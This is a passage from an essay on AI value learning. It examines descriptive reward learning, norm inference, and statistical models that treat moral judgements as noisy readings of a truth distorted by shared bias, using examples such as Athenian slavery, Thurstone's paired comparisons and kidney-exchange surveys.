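There are still good reasons to want a descriptive target. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) summarises one of them before criticising it. Human values may change over time and are too complicated to program by hand, so it can seem safer to align a system with whatever people decide they want. People also disagree about ethics, and a designer who corrected everyone's values would be imposing her own. A descriptive learner can be useful before anyone has settled those disagreements. Someone who uses a software agent to negotiate her rent wants it to pursue her priorities, even if a better person would have different ones.

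Modelling Edmund accurately also helps the neighbour. A system that modelled him as a kind man with poor self-control might offer him advice and leave him alone with the neighbour, whereas one with an accurate model could warn the neighbour.

This defence works better for learning Edmund's values than for acting on them. A system that maximises the reward it has learned from Edmund will help him hurt people, and its designers will have taken a moral position whether they meant to or not. DeepMind (2020), presenting a paper on AI and values, similarly says that technical work alone can't settle which values to choose. It looks for principles that treat people fairly and that most of them could support despite their disagreements. Such principles could govern what a system does with an accurate description of Edmund without changing the description.

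Critics doubt that learning what people want is enough. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017) warns that AI researchers could end up with systems that are very good at working out what a user wants but don't connect their actions to anything objectively valuable. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate the objection with a shopper. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to her, and she can buy it, leave without it or steal it. If she steals it, she may be caught and face a penalty of 100.

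Apart from a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket gains her 30, and stealing it gains her 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. Theft therefore gains her more whenever that chance is below about 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, theft gains her 50 on average. A learner that recovered her reward perfectly would infer that she should steal, and if she paid for the trinket, it would record an error that lost her 20.

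Arnold and colleagues recommend a hybrid system that stores moral norms as explicit logical rules and pursues reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. With a rule against leaving with unpaid goods, the system would buy the trinket. Like Harsanyi's exclusion, this rule adds a moral premise that the shopper's reward doesn't contain. Arnold and colleagues argue that explicit rules also make a system easier to correct and let it give reasons for its actions.

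Some of their other criticisms concern a different fault. In an experiment by Kasenberg and colleagues, a simulated robot looks after a patient who occasionally signals that he wants care or that he no longer does, and the robot should follow the most recent signal. The researchers trained an IRL program on demonstrations from an agent that planned to follow this norm, and in every one of 500 trials the program did the wrong thing in between 30 and 70 per cent of time steps. It failed because its description of the situation kept no record of the patient's last signal. Adding that information would fix the problem, though Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know the norm already to know what to add. Including more of the past in the description wouldn't help with the shoplifter, because the program can already learn the shoplifter's reward easily.

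Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to infer norms rather than rewards. Their program looks for a short logical rule that the observed conduct follows much more closely than random conduct would. Such a rule also describes the people observed, so the program could infer from a shop full of habitual thieves that customers are supposed to leave without paying. To get the rule against theft, someone would have to write it in or choose honest customers for the program to observe.

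## Moral judgements as noisy readings of a moral truth

A model of what Edmund values can't count his sadism as a mistake, because nothing in it stands for what is right. A researcher could add a quantity that does, and make it the target. She would then treat people's opinions about right and wrong as measurements of that quantity, much as a surveyor treats several slightly different readings of the height of one hill. Edmund's opinion that his cruelty is fine becomes a bad reading. (Someone who denies that there are moral facts will say that there is no hill. The model assumes there is one.)

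Surveyors deal with bad readings by averaging them. This can work for moral opinions if people make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the people of a town rate a landlord's practice of turning away foreign tenants, on a scale from −10 for a terrible wrong to 10 for something admirable. The rating that judge j gives on occasion t is

x(j, t) = T + B + P(j) + e(j, t)

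T is the moral truth about the practice. B is the shared bias, an error that all the judges make in the same direction. P(j) is judge j's personal bias, or how far her settled opinion lies from the town's average. The last term, e(j, t), is the noise in a single answer, such as from a bad mood or a misread question. In this model, a judge can be sincere, careful and consistent and still be wrong.

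Let the truth be −2 and the shared bias +3, and let individual ratings have a spread (a standard deviation) of 2. If 400 people answer once each, their average should be close to −2 + 3 = 1, with a standard error of

2 / √400 = 0.1

So the average will very probably fall between 0.8 and 1.2. The survey measures the town's mild approval precisely, but the practice is wrong. With 40,000 judges, the standard error would drop to 0.01, but the average would still be about 1.

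People sometimes cite *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) for the idea that pooling corrects moral error. Conitzer and colleagues were answering the worry that a machine trained on human judgements could never be morally better than people. They argue that pooling judgements "may" produce a morally better system than any individual, for example because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". This is right about each judge's personal error, P(j), but they don't extend the claim to the shared bias, B. In the landlord's town, about half of the 400 judges are closer to the truth than the average is. Without the shared bias, the average would usually be within 0.2 of the truth, and more than nine in ten judges would be more than 0.2 away.

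Pooling can also go wrong when nobody shares a bias. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to rank one option above another if every member does. It interprets this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. In an invented example, a strict judge rates two acts −4 and −6, and a lenient judge rates the same acts 6 and 4, so both think the first act better. But if the strict judge supplies nine-tenths of the ratings of the first act and the lenient judge nine-tenths of the ratings of the second, the pooled averages are −3 and 3, and the second act ranks higher. A researcher who records who judged what, and in which circumstances, can correct for this.

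### Truth and shared bias trade places

No amount of record-keeping would correct the landlord's 400 ratings, because they depend only on the sum of T and B. A truth of −2 with a shared bias of 3 predicts the same ratings as a truth of 1 with no bias, or a truth of 4 with a bias of −3. The planner and the reward trade off in the same way in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The researcher can put a prior on each quantity. Suppose she starts with both centred on zero, with a spread of s_T for the truth and s_B for the shared bias. After an unlimited number of ratings that average 1, her best estimate of the truth is

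s_T² / (s_T² + s_B²) × 1

If s_T is 3 and she trusts people enough to set s_B at 1, she estimates the truth at 0.9, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.95. If she sets s_B at 3, she estimates it at 0.5, with a remaining uncertainty of about 2.1. More judges would not improve either estimate, so her opinion of the landlord depends on how much she trusted the town to begin with.

Asking judges which of two acts is worse helps a little. Their answer depends on the difference between each act's sum of truth and bias, so a bias that raises every rating by 3 cancels out. But if the town is too lenient only about the treatment of foreigners, comparing the landlord with a shoplifter leaves the bias in place.

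### Majorities and mirror images

The Marquis de Condorcet asked a simpler version of this question in 1785, about judges who vote for one of two answers. If each of three judges is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, because the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, and a larger group would be right even less often.

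A shared bias can move people across the threshold in this result, from being right more than half the time to being right less than half the time. Suppose the landlord's judges only have to say whether the practice is wrong, and each calls it wrong when her rating is below zero. Without the shared bias, each would be right about 84 per cent of the time. With it, each is right about 31 per cent of the time, and the chance that a majority of 101 judges is right is below one in ten thousand.

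A researcher can't tell from the votes which kind of judges she has. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for cases where several observers, such as doctors examining the same patients, disagree and nobody knows the right answers. Their model gives each observer her own error rates and assumes that, given the true answer, observers' errors are independent of one another. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate everyone's error rates, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

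When there are two possible answers, every solution has a mirror image. Suppose that 30 per cent of the acts in a survey are wrong, and that each judge condemns 90 per cent of the wrong acts and 20 per cent of the permissible ones. Or suppose that 70 per cent of the acts are wrong, and that each judge condemns 20 per cent of the wrong acts and 90 per cent of the permissible ones. Every possible set of answers is equally probable on both suppositions. Researchers exclude the second, in which judges reliably condemn permissible acts and excuse wrong ones, by assuming that most judges do better than chance, often by taking the majority's answers as the first guess. Shejole and colleagues needed a similar assumption to decide which of their workers were adversaries.

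The assumption that people judge better than chance is reasonable for morality as a whole, since people who got everything backwards could hardly live together. But they can still share an error about one subject. If the people of a town rightly condemn murder, theft and fraud but wrongly accept slavery, they do much better than chance overall. Dawid and Skene's method would treat their agreement on all four as a sign of accuracy and rate the few who dissent about slavery as less accurate.

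### A whole society in error

Aristotle defends slavery in the first book of the *Politics*, arguing that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. He knew the objection, since he mentions others who held that slavery rests only on convention and force and is therefore unjust. Yet slavery remained legal in much of the world for another two thousand years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in most of its colonies.

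A survey of 400 free Athenians would probably have found a clear average in favour of slavery, with a small standard error. Almost everyone today would say that the survey had a large bias term, B. But we can say so only because we are confident about the moral truth, T, and the Athenians could have used the same equation to explain our opinion as a shared bias against a natural institution.

Such a survey would also have left out the slaves. B is an error shared by the people the researcher asks, so asking a wider range of people can turn part of it into visible disagreement. That would have helped a great deal in Athens, though it wouldn't have removed the bias completely. Freed slaves in Rome often bought slaves of their own, so having suffered under slavery didn't always lead people to reject it.

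*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which models choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, concludes that a machine needs to distinguish people acting on "socially inappropriate moral values" from people making mistakes. This distinction is right, but a slaveholder's values are not socially inappropriate in a slaveholding society. Judging each person against their society therefore identifies P(j), the person's departure from the society's values, but misses B, the error the whole society shares.

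### A century of measuring moral opinion

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone applied the theory of measurement to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He listed nineteen offences, including homicide, forgery and vagrancy, and paired each with every other, making 171 pairs. Participants judged which offence in each pair was more serious.

In Thurstone's theory, an offence strikes people as more serious at some times than at others. He called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion, and *The Measurement of Value* describes it as a gauge of the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of the thing judged. If the spread is the same for every offence, the share of people who put one above another shows how far apart the two are. A gap of one unit corresponds to 84 per cent agreement and a gap of two units to about 98 per cent, where the unit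 is the spread of the difference between two impressions. (Replacing his normal curve with a logistic one gives the Boltzmann rule for two options.)

According to the instructions, the purpose was "to ascertain the opinions of several groups of people about crimes". Thurstone's scale therefore measures T + B, and he doesn't claim otherwise. His list included adultery, seduction and bootlegging. The 171 comparisons could show how serious people in the 1920s thought seduction was compared with burglary, but not whether they were right.

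In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used similar comparisons to make decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a program searches for the swaps that allow the most transplants. When several solutions allow equally many, there must be a way to choose between them. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and should not count. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then showed 289 other people all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

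People chose the healthy young patient who rarely drank in 94.0 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent. Freedman and colleagues used the 8,092 choices to estimate a score for each patient, which corresponds to exp(β·V) in the Boltzmann rule. The first patient scored 1, and a patient who differed only in having drunk heavily scored 0.103. In a simulation of five years of matching, patients with the best profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the worst.

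Freedman and colleagues group their method with those that treat voting as a way to estimate an underlying truth. They also worry about biases, such as racial discrimination, that people show in their choices but reject on reflection, so they give the program only facts that most people consider relevant. This works well against biases that people disown, but most people can also be wrong about what is relevant. Suppose it is wrong to hold past drinking against a patient, perhaps because addiction leaves people little choice. The people surveyed thought that behaviour of this kind should count, so the model included drinking and its scores penalised patients for it.

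### Error, indecision or a change of mind

These surveys asked each person about each pair once. Repeating a question can separate the noise from the person's settled opinion. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled.

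Boerstler and colleagues analysed 52 people in the larger of their two studies. People gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, and between 86 and 88 per cent of the time on three divisive ones. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. Models of an imaginary judge who followed fixed rules agreed on only 88.6 per cent, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few choices.

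In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in his favour.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of people's inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues made participants confirm each choice, and participants went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds on one divisive pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. But the least stable group in Keswani and colleagues' study answered faster than another group that also wavered, so haste may explain some of the inconsistency.

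Indecision fits the measurement model better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient, and on divisive pairs people wavered more when the two priorities were close (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap). The model predicts this. If the noise in single answers has a spread of 1.2, a judge whose settled rating is 2 will give a negative answer about 5 per cent of the time, and one whose settled rating is 0.2 will do so about 43 per cent of the time. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose a different one each day without making a mistake, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients.

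Some people do change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about the same kind of decision, in which two participants changed their opinion about whether a patient's dependents should matter when asked for their reasons. Another said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then noticed they were using it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The more stable participants also came to rely on fewer facts. That could mean that they had worked out what they cared about, or that they were tired, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which.

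Averaging a person's answers improves a researcher's estimate if the answers vary because of noise, but if the person has learned something, the average mixes a better opinion with a worse one. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and published a pamphlet against the slave trade in 1788. If he had rated the trade at 3 in ten surveys before he changed his mind and at −8 in five surveys afterwards, his average would have been about −0.7, an opinion he never held.

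Preferring the later answer isn't a safe rule either, because opinions also change for bad reasons. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* describes a 1931 study in which 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 kinds of delinquency, watched a film about the life of a gambler about a week later, and compared them again. A child who judged gambling more harshly afterwards might have learned what it does to people, or might just have found the film frightening, and the answers would look the same in both cases.

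The stability of people's judgements is evidence about the noise term e, but not about the bias term B. Their judgements were most stable on the pairs where almost everyone agreed, and almost everyone could be making the same mistake about those pairs.

### Like-minded teachers

The same questions arise when a system learns from what people do instead of what they say. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider many teachers, each of whom acts perfectly on her own reward function. Each function is a set of weights on the features of an action, and teacher i's weights are

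w_i = w* + η_i

Here w* is the true set of weights, and η_i is random noise drawn separately for each teacher. This noise is in the teacher's values themselves, whereas in the Boltzmann model it affects how she acts on them. A teacher can therefore do wrong in good conscience while acting competently on her values, which is the personal kind of moral error.

Noothigattu and colleagues justify a common w* with an analogy from John Rawls. People who know a language share its grammar but break the rules when they are distracted or forget how a sentence began. Rawls thought people might similarly share a moral grammar that their conduct only approximates. The analogy doesn't fit the model exactly, because distraction and forgetfulness cause execution errors, which the teachers in the model never make.

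Noothigattu and colleagues prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning methods, which match the teachers' average conduct, do about as well as a teacher picked at random. In the worst case no method can do better, because two different truths can produce identical data even with infinitely many teachers. But in a simple setting where people make a single choice and the noise is normally distributed around zero, a program can often find the best option even when hardly anyone chooses it.

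In a hypothetical town choosing between three budgets, schools and hospitals really matter equally, with a weight of 1 each. The balanced budget gives one unit to both and is worth 2. The second gives two units to schools and takes a quarter of a unit from hospitals, so it is worth 1.75, and the third does the reverse. A resident who gives schools a weight of 1.3 and hospitals 0.9 values the balanced budget at 2.2 and the school budget at 2.375, so she votes for schools. If most people lean one way or the other, the balanced budget gets the fewest votes. When people lean equally in both directions, the program can infer that their weights probably centre on equal values for schools and hospitals. In simulations of similar problems with 500 teachers, its success rate was 100 per cent over a range of settings where the most popular option was usually wrong.

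This goes further than the pooled model of the hundred wallet finders, which could only side with the majority, but it still relies on the errors being centred on the truth. If everyone in the town also overvalues schools by 1, the centre of their weights is 2 for schools and 1 for hospitals, and the program will recommend the school budget. Assuming a common reward means treating what the teachers share as the truth and their disagreements as noise. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the result may be undesirable if the teachers' values aren't centred on "a reasonable moral system". They advise choosing teachers with care, but doing so requires knowing roughly what w* is.

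### What could reveal a shared bias

A surveyor who suspects that all her instruments are inaccurate can test them against each other under different conditions, look for a fault in how they work, or use a different kind of instrument, and each of these checks has a moral counterpart.

Errors that people share are easiest to catch when they vary with something irrelevant, such as the wording of a dilemma. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people can give consistently different answers to two descriptions of the same dilemma. If one wording produces an average of 1 and another an average of −1, at least one average must be off by 1 or more, because the act is the same. This comparison reveals an error but not the true value, which could be −2, in which case both wordings make people too lenient. Conitzer and colleagues add that a machine that has to predict human judgements should reproduce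 the effects of wording, while one that has to make coherent judgements may need to avoid them.

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is biased by explaining it with a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Slave owners, for example, had an obvious interest in thinking slavery permissible. Suppose that owners rated it at 4 on average and people with no stake in it at 1. The difference of 3 comes from self-interest rather than from anything about slavery, so a researcher has reason to subtract it. The sceptic can answer that this leaves everyone at 1, which is still approval, because the comparison can't detect bias that all the judges share. He can also ask why self-interest counts as a distortion when sympathy, which influences people just as much, does not. Most of us think that sympathy helps people see what is wrong with slavery, but that is itself a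 moral opinion. Some debunking arguments would also undermine all our moral judgements. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped our values so thoroughly that, if moral truths were independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. If that is right, the researcher has no sound judgements left with which to correct the others.

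A third approach checks moral judgements against each other. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead compares moral intuitions to noisy data and moral theory to a curve fitted to that data. A curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the pattern. The less reliable the points, the more sense it makes to accept a simple curve that misses some of them. Similarly, someone who thinks that intuitions are often wrong should be readier to give up a few of them for a simple and plausible principle. Conitzer and colleagues hope that machine learning might find such principles that people haven't noticed.

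Suppose that a principle against making innocent people suffer implies a rating of −5 for slavery, with an uncertainty of 1, while a survey gives a direct rating of 1, with a standard error of 0.1. A researcher combines the two ratings, weighting each by the inverse square of its uncertainty. If she counts only the standard error as the survey's uncertainty, the combined estimate is about 0.9. If she also allows for a bias that respondents share, with a standard deviation of 3, the estimate is about −4.4. A researcher who treats intuitions as data can therefore reject a nearly unanimous opinion, provided she allows for errors that nearly everyone shares.

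The sceptic replies that the same people supply the principle and the intuition, so a shared bias can affect both. People can also make the two consistent without giving up the intuition. Aristotle could accept slavery without contradicting himself because he thought that natural slaves lacked the capacity to direct their own lives. Evidence could refute the factual part of this view, but a slaveholder who accepted the evidence could still revise the principle so that it protected only citizens.

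The essay *Value learning for moral essentialists* applies a similar hope to machines. It grants that a machine that learned a list of the rules people follow would become morally outdated, but argues that a machine that learned the intuitions and dispositions behind people's judgements might become an abolitionist if sent back to the 1700s. This is possible, but most people in the 1700s had those dispositions too and did not become abolitionists. The machine would have to give more weight to sympathy and consistency, and less to custom and self-interest, than most people at the time did, and it could not learn those weights by copying the average person.

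The most useful addition would be a different kind of instrument, because its errors would be separate from the judges'. Some philosophers think moral facts provide one, because they are natural facts with observable effects. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and freedom, and that people discover what belongs to the cluster partly through political and social experience. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is morally right is, roughly, what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He suggested that a society that disregards one group's interests tends to produce discontent and unrest. On this view, people could observe the injustice of slavery in escapes and revolts, and in the force owners needed to prevent them, whatever free people would have said about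 it in a survey.

If evidence free of the public's shared bias, B, gave a reading of −2 for a practice that the public rated at 1, the researcher could infer that B is about 3. The researcher couldn't infer this from more surveys, because their readings would also contain B.

The standard objection, which Gilbert Harman had already raised in 1977, is that moral facts don't help explain what we observe. Slaves revolted because they were suffering and hated captivity, and adding that slavery was unjust seems to explain nothing more. Railton can answer that the injustice partly consists in that suffering, much as heat consists in the motion of molecules, so the two don't compete as explanations. I think this answer is coherent, but it relies on his account of rightness, which an Athenian who denied that a slave's interests count equally would not have accepted.

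Unrest is also an inconsistent measure of wrongness, because it depends on whether the victims have the means to resist as well as on how badly others treat them. Slaves who worked together on large plantations could organise a revolt more easily than servants scattered among private houses. People can also rebel to defend a wrong, as the Southern states of America did in 1861 to keep slavery. To estimate T from unrest, a researcher would have to calibrate the measure on cases where she already knew how wrong the treatment was, which requires the same moral labels as the anchor tasks.
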